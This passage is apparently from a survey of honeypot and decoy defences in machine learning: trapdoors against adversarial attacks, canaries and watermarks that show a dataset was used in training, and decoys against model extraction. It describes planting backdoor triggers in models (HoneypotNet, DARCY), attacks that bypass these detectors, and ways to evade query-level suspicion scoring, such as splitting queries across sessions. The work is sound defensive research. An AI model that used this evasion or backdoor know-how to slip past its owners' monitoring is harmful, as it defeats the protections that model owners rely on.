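The owner generates a random secret key that sets which pixels to alter and by how much. The owner adds the resulting pattern, called a watermark, to some of the training images and gives those images random wrong labels. The model learns to associate the watermark with mistakes, so an attacker who follows the gradients towards a mistake tends to reproduce part of the watermark. The detector checks whether the pixels specified by the key match the watermark.

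Abdou and colleagues' detector caught 54.0% of the adversarial images of handwritten digits and wrongly flagged 14.1% of the ordinary ones. On CIFAR10 it caught 50.5% and wrongly flagged 37.8%, which is not much better than flagging images at random. They report that their method reveals 69.5% of adversaries, but in their results table that figure is the detector's overall accuracy on handwritten digits, which also counts ordinary images it correctly accepted.

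The results also depended heavily on the attack. On handwritten digits, the detector was 97.5% accurate against PGD, which spreads changes across the whole image and so reproduces much of the watermark. It was 45% accurate against an attack designed to change the image as little as possible. An attacker could avoid detection fairly often by choosing an attack that changes the image less, even without knowing that the watermark existed.

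The watermark is safe only while the key is secret. Abdou and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the model's weights and training data, but presumably not the altered training images, since those would reveal the watermark. They also compared adversarial examples from watermarked and ordinary models and concluded that an attacker couldn't tell them apart statistically.

### DARCY and traps for text

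Text classifiers have a similar weakness. An attacker can find a short phrase, called a universal trigger, that changes the model's answer when added to almost any text. For example, one classifier labels "this movie is awesome" as positive but "zoning zoombie this movie is awesome" as negative. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, found that two-word triggers reduced one movie review classifier's accuracy to below 2%. To find a trigger, the attacker starts with a neutral phrase such as "the the the" and repeatedly swaps in words that lower the loss for the label they want.

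DARCY trains trapdoors into the model for this search to find. To protect the "positive" label, the owner might add the words "queen gambit" to negative reviews and train the model to call those reviews positive. The training loss has the same two parts as in the image defence, one for ordinary examples and one for examples with the trapdoor. An attacker searching for words that make the model call a review positive should then find "queen gambit" or a similar phrase. Since the phrase may not match exactly, a second neural network uses the output of the classifier's last layer to estimate whether the text contains a trigger.

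"Awful" would make a poor trapdoor for the positive label, because the model would have to learn to treat a negative word as a sign of a positive review. DARCY therefore searches for words that already push negative reviews away from the negative class, and keeps the trapdoors for different labels well apart. It can also plant several trapdoors for each label, in case an attacker discovers one.

Le and colleagues report detection rates of up to 99% with false-positive rates below 2% in most cases, and little change in performance on ordinary text. They also tested attackers who try to avoid the trapdoors, for instance by discarding the 20 best triggers and using the next one. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that this strategy failed against models with more than about five trapdoors.

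Peng and colleagues then broke DARCY with an approach much like Carlini's. Their search keeps only triggers that produce roughly the same detector output as ordinary text, then picks the ones that mislead the classifier most. On movie reviews, with a convolutional network as the classifier, DARCY's detection rate fell from 99.5% against the original attack to 1.7% against the new one, and the classifier's accuracy under attack was 0.7%. With BERT, a larger language model, the detection rate fell from 91.7% to 49.8%, and the detector also flagged 30.5% of ordinary reviews.

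They describe this as a black-box attack, meaning one that doesn't require access to the model's internals. But the search uses the detector's output for each candidate trigger, which an outsider would not normally see. The result shows that DARCY fails when an attacker can query the detector or a good copy of it, but it is weaker evidence about attackers who see only the classifier's outputs.

### Later uses of the idea

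Trapdoors still appear in surveys of defences. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the original claim that they detect adversarial inputs accurately, but doesn't mention the attacks that broke the defence.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) applies the honeypot idea to a different problem, training data that an attacker has already poisoned with a backdoor. The method attaches an extra "honeypot" branch to the network during training. Backdoors tend to form simple shortcuts between a trigger and a label, and the branch gives these shortcuts an easy place to form. The method steers suspicious examples towards the branch and ordinary ones towards the main network, so that the owner can remove the branch and keep a clean model. This decoy works by influencing training, so it doesn't depend on an attacker finding it.

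### Why a trapdoor doesn't detect a break-in

Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker already has the model's weights. A trapdoor gives no warning when someone copies the file. The attacker can search for adversarial examples on their own computer, where the owner's detector isn't running. The detector can raise an alarm only when they submit an altered image to the owner's system. A thief who wants the model for its abilities has no reason to do that, and can use the copy indefinitely without setting off an alarm.

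An alarm shows only that an input resembles a manipulated one. It doesn't prove that anyone stole the model, because the sender might have trained a substitute on the model's answers or estimated its gradients through the public interface.

Trapdoors are so vulnerable to attackers who know about them because an attacker with a copy of the model can try thousands of images unobserved and submit only one that works. Testing a network decoy, by contrast, usually sets off its alarm.

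Shan and colleagues suggest replacing both the detector and the trapdoor if either leaks. The owner first has to learn about the leak, which requires a different kind of alarm, such as a honeytoken stored beside the real weights.

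## From 2019: planted records and marked training data

Owners of training data plant fakes in it to detect theft or to prove later that a model was trained on the data. A live record contains a web address, mailbox or access key that nobody else uses, and it raises an alarm when a thief tries it. Marked data leaves a statistical trace in any model trained on it, which the owner can look for after the theft, but it raises no alarm. A thief who trains a model without reading the individual records will probably never set off a live record. Marked data doesn't help against a thief who only reads or resells the data, because there is no model to test.

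### Records that raise an alarm

Programmers usually test ordinary software on made-up data, but a model has to learn from real data. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a security guide for AI developers, points out that the environment where people build models therefore holds sensitive information. A thief who finds a store of training data has good reason to believe the records are genuine.

A company can add an invented customer, with her own email address, to a collection of support letters. The company has never given out the address, so a message to it suggests that somebody has copied the record. The address should be hard to guess, because spammers also try common names. A fake access key works the same way when someone tries it on the service it appears to belong to. As with the fake logins in executives' mailboxes, using a different address or key in each copy shows which one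 leaked.

A web address gives weaker evidence, since crawlers and link checkers open addresses automatically. It could still be useful in image collections that list the addresses of pictures instead of containing them, such as LAION-400M, which OWASP gives as an example. A thief who wants to train on such a private list has to download the pictures, and would request the fake address along with the real ones. The owner's download program would do the same unless it skips the fakes.

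A live record exposes a theft only if the thief uses it. Some visitors to Bowen and colleagues' decoy machines tried the fake credentials, but they were browsing a stranger's computer. Someone who copies a million letters to train a model has little reason to write to any of the senders.

### Canaries and exposure

The method for marking text came from privacy research. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a security conference in 2019, examined whether language models memorise private details from their training text. Its test inserts a canary, a piece of text with a random part, into the training data, then checks whether the model assigns it a higher probability than similar text that was never there.

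In one experiment they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news. They then ranked all one billion possible nine-digit numbers by log-perplexity, which is lower for text that the model assigns a higher probability. The planted number ranked first at 14.63, and the runner-up, which differed by one digit, had 18.56. Each extra point halves the probability, so the planted number was about 15 times as likely under the model as the runner-up.

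They turned the rank into a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank).

A canary that ranks first among a billion has an exposure of about 30. One in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1, which is what chance would typically produce.

The number of copies needed for memorisation varied widely. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs completely memorised a canary after four copies. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails, was trained on about a billion sequences. Even 10,000 copies gave an exposure of only 10 in that model, which means that about one in 1,000 possible phrases would rank as high as the planted one.

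Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in models that they or their colleagues trained, to make those models safer. Researchers still use the score for this purpose. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuned models (those trained further on a smaller dataset), because a ranking can reveal slight memorisation even when the model never writes out the secret. A data owner has the harder task of convincing other people that a suspect trained a model on the owner's data.

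### The rank test

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, adapted the ranking to this task. With 1,000 strings, the test works like this:

1. The owner draws 1,000 random strings of the same length.
2. The owner picks one of them at random, adds it to many documents and publishes the documents. The other 999 stay secret.
3. When a suspect model appears, the owner measures its loss on all 1,000 strings. The loss is lower for text that the model finds more predictable.
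4. The owner sorts the strings from lowest loss to highest and finds the position of the planted one.

A model that never saw the planted string has no reason to favour it over the other 999. The chance that it ranks first anyway is 1 in 1,000. In general, if the planted string has rank r among M strings, the chance of a rank at least that good is

p = r / M.

A planted string in 40th place gives p = 0.04, which is weak evidence. To reach one in a million, the owner needs a million strings. When the planted string beats all the others, Wei and colleagues also report how far ahead it is, as a Z-score:

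Z = (loss on the planted string − average loss on the others) / standard deviation of the others.

If the planted string has a loss of 5, and the others average 9 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then Z = −8.

The 1-in-1,000 figure holds however the suspect built the model, provided the owner chose the string at random beforehand. An owner who saw the results first and then claimed that the top-ranked string was the planted one could make any model appear to have trained on the data, so it would be wise to deposit the full list and the choice with a notary before publication. Repeated testing can also lead to false accusations, because an owner who tests 1,000 innocent models should expect about one of them to rank the string first.

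Even a fair test gives only the probability that a model which never saw the string would produce this result, not the probability that the suspect is innocent. It also doesn't show how the string reached the suspect, who may have bought a licensed copy or collected a page that quoted the marked document.

### How many copies a text needs

Wei and colleagues tried two marks. The first is a string of random characters at the end of each document, which a publisher could hide in the code of a web page. The second replaces some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. A reader sees no difference, but the model receives different tokens, the words and pieces of words it processes.

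In small models, marking more documents helped, but only slightly beyond about 200. Longer strings gave clearer results, because averaging the loss over more tokens reduces random variation. The mark was weaker with a larger training set and stronger with a larger model. When several owners used the lookalike method on their own documents, their marks weakened each other, which didn't happen with random strings.

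To test a much larger model, Wei and colleagues looked for hashes that were already in its training data. Hashes look almost exactly like random strings, and programmers often post them on forums. The model, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters (individual weights) and was trained on a public collection that included such posts. With a threshold that should wrongly flag fewer than 5% of unseen strings, detection became reliable for hashes that occurred at least 90 times. Some 128-character hashes were extremely easy to detect after as few as 12 occurrences, while 32-character ones needed more than 100. These counts are rough. Two long hashes that occurred often gave weak results because most of the copies were in a single document.

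In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues reported less encouraging results from a controlled experiment. They inserted machine-written passages into public-domain books that were then used to train CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. To detect these traps, they divided CroissantLLM's loss on each passage by another model's loss on it, which corrects for passages that are hard for any model to predict. The table shows the AUC for telling planted passages from ones that weren't in the training data, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

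| Length of the trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the longest and most frequent traps worked reasonably well. A trap of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times adds 100,000 tokens, and the average book in the experiment had 98,000. An author would have to double the book's length for a test that still ranks the wrong passage higher one time in four. Meeus and colleagues accept that this may be impractical for books and suggest that online publishers spread traps across many articles instead.

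The contrast with BLOOM fits what Wei and colleagues found about size. BLOOM has about 135 times as many parameters as CroissantLLM but learned from roughly an eighth as much text. An owner therefore can't know how many copies are enough without knowing something about the thief's model. Traps are also easier to detect when their text is less predictable. Among the longest and most frequent traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable passages to 0.8 for the least predictable. Random hashes are about as unpredictable as text can be.

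### Marked images

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, had already developed a way to mark pictures without visible additions. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers called features, then compares them with a list of weights for each label. The pictures' owner chooses a random direction u for each label and alters the pixels slightly to shift the features in that direction, using the same gradient calculation as an adversarial attack. A model trained on these pictures partly relies on the shift to recognise the label, so its weights w for that label turn towards u.

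With access to the weights, the owner can measure the cosine similarity between u and w. If the model never saw the marked pictures, the similarity is random, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of features. With 512 features, the standard deviation is 1/√512, or about 0.044, so a similarity of 0.2 would be about 4.5 standard deviations above the average. The full test combines the evidence from all the labels. Because two networks rarely arrange their features in the same way, the owner first has to use unmarked pictures to map the suspect model's features to those of the network used to make the marks.

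Sablayrolles and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million pictures with 1,000 labels. When 1% of the pictures were marked, the researchers detected that a new network had been trained on them, with p below 1 in 10,000, and the network's accuracy hardly changed. They could also detect this in networks of a different design from the one used to create the mark. With 1% marked, p ranged from about 7 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8 million, depending on the design.

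Detection is harder for a data owner who can't inspect the suspect model's weights. Comparing the model's loss on marked and unmarked pictures detected the mark only when about 20% of the training data carried it. If the model's service returns a probability for every label, the owner can train a copy on those outputs and inspect the copy's weights. This method detected the mark when 2% of the training data carried it.

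Later methods extend the idea. *X-Mark* (2026) uses a model's output probabilities to verify that it was trained on marked medical images, with p below 0.001. *From Compression to Accountability* (2026) gives each user a differently marked version of a small synthetic dataset, so the owner can also trace who leaked it. But a mark protects only the copies that carry it. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of image protection, notes that owners whose pictures are already online may have had no chance to mark them. These owners have to use statistical tests on unmarked data, which give less certain results.

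### Marks in the wording

Random strings and repeated passages spoil a text for readers, so researchers have looked for marks that preserve its meaning. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces the least predictable words in a sentence with synonyms that are even less predictable.

Another approach uses a language model to rewrite the documents. At each step, a secret key divides the possible next words into favoured and ordinary ones, and the model chooses favoured words more often than it otherwise would. If the key marks a quarter of the vocabulary as favoured, about 25% of the words in normal text will be favoured, but the rewritten text may contain 40%. A model trained on the rewritten text picks up a little of this preference. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis, reports this effect in models fine-tuned on watermarked instructions and calls it "radioactivity".

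Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) found in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* that the standard formulas for p can be wrong here, because a model may happen to favour the words that a particular key selects. They therefore use a rank test, in which the owner scores the suspect model's predictions with the real key and many random ones, then checks where the real key ranks.

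They fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on documents about invented events. The marked text made up between 0.05% and 6.3% of the training tokens, and detection ranged from close to guessing at the low end to perfect at the high end. Tests that compare the model's loss on documents it did and didn't see performed at least as well on unmarked text. But those tests require similar unpublished documents, or extra models with known training data, and most owners have neither. The watermark test is also demanding, because the owner must obtain the suspect model's prediction for every next token in the marked documents.

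Many commercial services return only finished text, but invented facts can still work as a watermark. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) describes inserting plausible statements about things that don't exist, then asking the suspect model ordinary questions about them. However, the data's owner has to publish false statements, which would ruin a reference work.

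In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) avoid this by making certain pairs of words appear together more often. They draw 250 secret pairs at random, such as "primarily" and "occurs", and have a language model lightly edit the documents so that both words of a pair appear in the same passage. The owner later asks the suspect model for thousands of short texts and counts how many of the secret pairs appear together unusually often. If 2% of all possible pairs do, about 5 of the 250 secret pairs should do so by chance, and 15 or more would do so only about once in 5,000 tests.

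Huang and colleagues detected their mark in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% level. An earlier method that also uses only the model's answers, described in *Leave No TRACE* (2025), succeeded in 36 of the same 60 runs. A watermark of the kind Kirchenbauer and colleagues use succeeded in 10 when the test used only generated text. These results are encouraging for owners of specialised datasets. But Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their models in three passes over 1,000 marked examples, and each test collected 20,000 answers. A few hundred marked articles among trillions of words would leave a much weaker signal.

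### Deduplication, filtering and paraphrase

Developers can remove a mark by accident when they clean their training data. Deduplication, for example, threatens marks that depend on repetition. Most developers remove duplicate documents, but a trap repeated in different articles survives this. Removing repeated passages as well would leave only one copy, and Meeus and colleagues could barely detect traps that appeared once. They argue that developers will hesitate to do this because finding repeated passages takes a lot of computation and removing them can harm the model. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes fuzzy traps, whose copies differ slightly, so that a search for exact repeats misses them.

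Quality filters discard text that looks unnatural, such as text with too many special characters, so they are more likely to remove random strings than readable traps. Meeus and colleagues report that the filters they considered didn't affect their traps. They also hid a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a common crawler collected it, although a developer who keeps only the visible text would lose it. Converting lookalike letters back to ordinary ones would erase Wei and colleagues' second mark.

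A thief who knows about the marks can search for them. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) tests whether someone could find canaries in DNA data before training. Statistical features of the sequences helped little, but the canaries were 64 letters long and the real sequences were 256, so a simple length filter would have removed every canary. Sablayrolles and colleagues expect that analysing a network's features would probably reveal their image marks too.

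Paraphrasing destroys a random string and presumably most of a watermark's word preferences. An invented fact is more likely to survive, because a faithful paraphrase repeats it. Huang and colleagues tried lighter changes, such as deleting words and swapping in synonyms, and found that detection worsened only modestly. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) claims an AUC above 0.86 after a full paraphrase, using canaries that steer a document towards particular topics. However, it derives the strength of its canaries from earlier studies, so the claim needs to be confirmed on models trained on paraphrased documents.

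All of these steps lead to missed thefts but not to false accusations, so a negative result doesn't rule out theft.

### Keeping fakes out of one's own models

The owner usually trains models on the same data and has to keep the fakes out. For marked documents and pictures, the simplest method is to keep the unmarked originals and train only on those. Invented records have no originals, so the owner needs a list of them, which can be stored as hashes. The training program can then drop every record whose hash is on the list. This has to happen before any other processing, since changing a single character changes the hash. Labeling the fakes inside the dataset would be easier, but a thief could use the labels to find and delete them.

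OWASP recommends hashing dataset entries to detect tampering and storing sensitive data in separate areas with their own access rights. Both measures can help here. The list of fake records belongs in an area that few people can read, because a thief who finds it can use it to remove them. Decoy storage folders cause less trouble than fake records because no training program needs to open them.

If a fake record gets into the training data, the model may repeat it to customers. In *The Secret Sharer*, four copies were enough for a translation model to memorize a planted sentence. If the owner's model prints an invented customer's address, anyone might write to it, so the owner can no longer treat a message to that address as a sign of theft.

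The harm from marking data is less obvious. In an experiment by Sablayrolles and colleagues, the mark passed from one model to another that had learned only from the first one's answers. If the owner's own model carries the mark, a company that trained on its answers with permission could fail the test without having used the dataset. A real thief could use the same explanation as a defence. Sablayrolles and colleagues found the loss of accuracy negligible as long as fewer than 10% of the pictures carried the mark.

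After training, the owner can search the model's output for the fakes. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, includes a canary and looks first for an exact match, then for near matches in which the model has changed a character or added a space. The same canary appears in the test's public files and its unpublished questions. If a model reproduces it although its developers never had access to the public files, the unpublished questions have probably leaked. Developers who collect data from the whole web could hardly establish that they never had such access, so a separate canary for the unpublished questions would make the result much clearer.

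### Mazes for web crawlers

Some website owners use false pages to make copying more expensive, without trying to detect or prove it. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for other companies, introduced a maze of such pages, AI Labyrinth, in 2025. Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?* reports that a small number of publishers and online shops are testing endless mazes of plausible but worthless pages that only crawlers will see. The crawler's operator pays to download and process the pages, and may train a model on nonsense. Simon Wistow, co-founder of Cloudflare's competitor Fastly, told Digiday that the aim is to make scraping unprofitable for the many small operators who now do it at almost no cost. Serving the pages also costs the website money, and Wistow asks how much it would cost to serve 20 million of them to one persistent crawler. Frederick Jahn, co-founder of Centennal,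 objects that websites often fail to recognise disguised crawlers and so never send them into the maze. Wistow says that some large shops have had initial success, but he names no customers and the article gives no measurements.

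## From 2020: decoy answers for those who copy a model through its interface

An ordinary honeypot can't catch model extraction, because an attacker who trains a copy on a model's answers uses the same interface as every customer. Since 2020, researchers have tried using the answers as decoys, first by giving wrong answers to suspicious queries and later by giving answers that plant a hidden trigger in the copy or waste the attacker's queries.

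### How model extraction works

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2020), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, give the example of a service that names the breed of a dog in a photo. An attacker who has hardly any dog photos can still copy it:

1. Collect pictures to send. Photos of cats will do, and so will artificial pictures made by altering a few real photos of dogs.
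2. Send each picture to the service and record the answer, which is often a probability for every breed.
3. Train a new model, the clone, to give the same answers to the same pictures.
4. If the clone isn't good enough, use it to choose more pictures, such as those it is least certain about, and repeat.

Cat photos work because the probabilities the service returns contain a lot of information. If it gives a cat a 60% chance of being one breed and a 30% chance of being another, the clone learns something about the shapes and colours the original associates with each. Kariyappa and Qureshi report that clones can reach 99% of the original's accuracy.

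Attackers copy a language model the same way, except that they collect text. AI companies often call this distillation. Google reported in February 2026 that it had found more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign against its Gemini models. The range of questions suggested that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

The attacker trains the copy on their own computers, so the model's owner sees only the queries. For a language model, Dai and Dong (2026) write in *Let Them Steal*, the owner sees each query's text, length and arrival time, and the session or key that sent it. A single query, such as a cat photo, could come from an attacker or from a customer playing with the service. In *HoneypotNet*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) assume that the owner can't tell an attacker's queries from anyone else's, while Kariyappa and Qureshi assume that the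 owner often can.

### Wrong answers to unusual queries

Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence, adaptive misinformation, relies on the attacker not having enough suitable data. A classifier is usually less confident about pictures unlike those it learned from, so the highest probability it gives any label is a rough measure of how familiar a picture is. The owner strengthens this effect by also training the model to spread its probability evenly over all the labels when shown unrelated pictures. The owner then trains a second model to give wrong answers.

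A 2019 preprint of the same paper gives the rule for combining the two models:

answer = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x), where α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν(y_max − τ)))

Here f(x) is the real model's list of probabilities for picture x, f̂(x) is the wrong model's list, and y_max is the highest probability in f(x). The owner chooses the threshold τ. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, which makes the switch between the models abrupt. Suppose τ is 0.9. A dog photo with a y_max of 0.95 gives α = 1 / (1 + e^50), which is almost 0, so the customer gets the real answer. A cat photo with a y_max of 0.6 gives an α of almost 1, so the customer gets the wrong model's answer.

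Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defence on four image tasks and report that it lowered the clone's accuracy by up to 40% while reducing accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. On a task with 17 kinds of flower, the clone's accuracy was 14.3%, compared with 63.6% under an older defence that distorts every answer. At that setting, however, the defence also reduced the accuracy of the owner's model from 98.2% to 91.1%.

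For a service that receives 100,000 honest queries a day, even a loss of half a percentage point means 500 extra wrong answers daily. The customers who get them can't tell that they are wrong. These customers probably have unusual pictures, such as a photo of a rare breed or a badly lit one, and may need the service most. Kariyappa and Qureshi also acknowledge that the defence doesn't suit customers who use the model's confidence scores in later calculations, because it changes those scores.

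The defence has one advantage over earlier detectors, which looked for suspicious patterns in each user's queries. Attackers working together could avoid those detectors by dividing the queries among themselves. Adaptive misinformation examines every query separately, so dividing the queries makes no difference.

Attackers can do better with more realistic data. Someone with a large collection of dog photos gets mostly correct answers, and the defence has little effect. An attacker could also keep only the confident answers, which are more likely to come from the real model. In the preprint, Kariyappa and Qureshi argue, without an experiment, that this would leave the attacker with few usable answers and that the owner could make the wrong model's answers equally confident. The preprint also reports that the defence worked less well against attackers who start with 150 real examples and alter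 them repeatedly. When those attackers used only the top label from each answer, the defence was at best slightly better than the older one.

### A trigger that the copy inherits

HoneypotNet, by Wang and colleagues, alters the answers that everyone receives, without trying to identify attackers. A model trained on these answers acquires a hidden trigger, a small square of pixels that makes it answer with a label the owner has chosen. The trapdoors of Shan and colleagues were also deliberate weaknesses, but they required the owner to train the whole model with altered pictures. HoneypotNet replaces only the model's last layer, which converts internal features into a probability for each label.

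The attacker trains the copy on their own pictures, which don't contain the square. The weakness therefore has to pass to the copy through the answers to ordinary pictures. To achieve this, Wang and colleagues rehearse the theft. They repeat three steps 30 times:

1. Send pictures to the protected model and train a small "shadow" model on its answers, as a thief would.
2. Search for a square of pixels that makes the shadow model choose the target label, whatever else is in the picture. The search follows the gradient, as in an ordinary adversarial attack.
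3. Adjust the new last layer so that it treats ordinary pictures as before but gives the target label to any picture with the square.

The third step minimises

ℓ(H(x), F(x)) + ℓ(H(x + δ), y_target).

F is the original model, H is the model with its new last layer, δ is the square, and ℓ measures how far an answer is from the desired one. The first term keeps the service useful to customers, and the second creates the weakness. Models that give similar answers often share adversarial weaknesses, so a copy of H tends to respond to the square too.

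To test a suspect model, the owner adds the square to pictures that don't belong to the target label and counts how many the model assigns to that label. Suppose the target is "truck" and the model labels 55 out of 100 altered pictures of cats and ships as trucks. Wang and colleagues suggest a threshold such as 10%, so 55% would be strong evidence of copying.

Wang and colleagues tried five extraction attacks on models for four image collections, with 30,000 queries per attack. In the ownership test, the copies gave the target label to between 52% and 93% of the altered pictures. For copies of an unprotected model trained on the CIFAR10 photos, the figure was at most 2%. The owner's attempts to force the target label on any picture succeeded between 57% and 92% of the time. The method worked even against an attack that uses only the top label from each answer, which would defeat a defence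 that hides its signal in the probabilities. Success also depended on the copy's design, ranging from 52% to 97% across five designs for one of the attacks.

HoneypotNet lets the owner prove the theft later, if they find the copy and can send it pictures, but it doesn't prevent the theft. On CIFAR10, one attack produced a copy with 82.3% accuracy, compared with 83.0% when the original was unprotected. Wang and colleagues also suggest using the trigger to sabotage the copy and so deter thieves. To do this, the owner would have to get the trigger square into pictures that the thief's customers submit.

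They checked whether an attacker could find or remove the trigger. One method for detecting backdoors could hardly distinguish pictures with the square from clean ones, and a method that removes suspicious units left the trigger working. But they didn't test the simplest countermeasure, training the copy further on correctly labelled pictures. A thief might do this anyway to improve the copy and could weaken the trigger by accident.

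An attacker who worked out the trigger pattern from a copy could presumably also use it on the real service. Wang and colleagues say that the defence adds no risk to the original model, because only the new layer contains the backdoor. However, that layer is part of the service customers use, and step 3 trains it to respond to the square.

### The knowledge honeypot

Dai and Dong designed Knowledge Trap, a defence for language models, to make attackers waste their limited number of questions on true but useless information. An attacker who wants to copy a medical model learns little of value from answers about humoral pathology, the old theory that imbalances between bodily fluids cause disease.

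The defence targets attacks in which a program uses each answer to choose its next question. The program picks out the names and technical terms in an answer, then asks about those its copy of the model predicts least well. A question about high blood pressure might lead to one about a kidney hormone, and the answer to that might suggest more topics. Knowledge Trap inserts extra terms into the answers, which lead the program away from anything useful.

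The owner first builds a collection of decoy topics. Dai and Dong had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest more than 4,000 each for medicine, finance and law. The topics were obsolete ideas, minor classification systems and rarely needed procedures. They filtered out topics that shared too many terms with the benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for each field. They then trained a small model on 50 questions and answers about each remaining topic and kept the topic only if the model's score rose by no more than 0.02. This left 1,500 topics per field. The stored answer for each topic mentions three other topics, and none of these links leads back to useful material. The calls to Gemini cost about $5 per field.

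To decide when to start using the decoys, the system calculates a suspicion score for each query:

score = 0.20 + 0.15 · L + 0.15 · K + min(0.35, 0.7 · n / B)

L is 1 if the query has at least eight tokens and 0 if it is shorter. K is 1 if the query contains a word such as "define", "explain" or "which". B is the attacker's total query budget, and n is the number of queries so far in the session. When the score passes 0.6, the system adds a sentence to its normal answer, mentioning a decoy topic as if it were related. It chooses from 20 wordings so that an attacker can't simply delete a fixed phrase. If the attacker then asks about the decoy topic, the system returns the stored answer, which names three more decoy topics. The system never blocks users or slows them down.

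### How much the trap reduces copying

Dai and Dong used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the model under attack and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, as the copy. They measured how often the two agreed on benchmark questions. With 500 queries, average agreement over five benchmarks fell from 44.0% without a defence to 37.8% with Knowledge Trap. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it fell from 62.3% to 54.1%. The copy's accuracy on those questions fell from 58.3% to 50.1%, while GPT-4.1 scored 78.0%.

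The copy still learned a good deal. Despite the defence, the more skilful attacker reached 54.1% agreement on MedQA, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who chose questions at random and faced no defence. The defence lowered agreement by 11.3 percentage points with 1,000 queries but by only 8.1 with 2,000, because the attacker had begun to use up the decoy topics.

The effect also depends on how the attacker chooses questions. The table shows results on MedQA with 500 queries.

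| How the attacker chooses questions | Fall in agreement (percentage points) | Queries spent on decoy topics | Sessions in which the decoys started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows terms in earlier answers | 7.8 | 75.5% | 91.2% |
| Picks the least certain from a fixed pool | 4.4 | 29.8% | 81.2% |
| Writes new ones where the copy is learning worst | 2.6 | 15.5% | 83.5% |
| Uses a fixed list | 2.7 | 20.0% | 51.0% |
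| Imitates ordinary users' questions | 0.9 | 7.7% | 15.0% |

The last reduction, 0.9 points, is smaller than its reported standard deviation of 1.1, so the trap may have no effect on such an attacker. The campaign that Google described sounds more like imitation of ordinary use than a search from term to term, because it covered a wide variety of tasks. It was also at least 50 times larger than the biggest attack Dai and Dong tested, so 1,500 decoy topics would divert very little of it.

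Dai and Dong also tested attackers who know about the defence. Some countermeasures hurt the attacker. For example, discarding answers that seemed irrelevant to the field reduced agreement by up to 15.8 points, because the filter also removed good answers. Trying to recognise and remove the added sentences helped only slightly. The most effective countermeasure was to divide the 500 queries among 20 sessions. Because the suspicion score restarts with each session, the reduction in agreement shrank to 1.1 points (standard deviation 1.4). Dai and Dong suggest adding up suspicion across all the sessions of an account or key. An attacker with many accounts could avoid that too, unless the owner can link them.

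### Honest users and a problem with the score

A false alarm does less harm here than under adaptive misinformation, because the customer still gets the normal answer, followed by a true but irrelevant sentence. Dai and Dong found no false alarms in 8,242 benchmark questions, or in 500 simulated sessions of 50 questions each.

But according to their own formula, neither test could have produced one. A question on its own scores at most 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.50, apart from a tiny contribution from n. With B set to 500, the 50th question in a session scores at most 0.57. The score can't pass 0.6 until the 72nd question:

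0.50 + 0.7 × 72 / 500 ≈ 0.601.

A more informative test simulated heavy users, including a student who asks 100 quick questions about definitions, and also produced no false alarms. But a student who kept asking longer questions containing "explain" would set off the defence from the 72nd question onwards. Dai and Dong did not test the defence on real customers.

The formula also conflicts with their results for attackers. They report that the system identified the main attacker at the fifth query, when the formula gives a score of at most about 0.51. They give the attacker's average score as 0.86, but the highest possible score is 0.85. They also report that the decoys started at the 22nd query of 25-query sessions, although the score could not have passed 0.54 in a session that short. Their program may use a different formula from the one they published. Until somebody resolves the discrepancy,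 the figures for detection and for false alarms are both unreliable. A real owner would also have to choose B without knowing how many queries an attacker plans to send.

Even without the detector, the decoy topics lowered agreement on MedQA by 3.9 points, compared with 8.2 points with it. Dai and Dong also compared their defence with HoneypotNet, which lowered average agreement by 1.6 points and reduced accuracy for honest users by about 1.5%. The comparison is a poor test of HoneypotNet's main purpose, which is to prove a theft.

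### False content in openly released models

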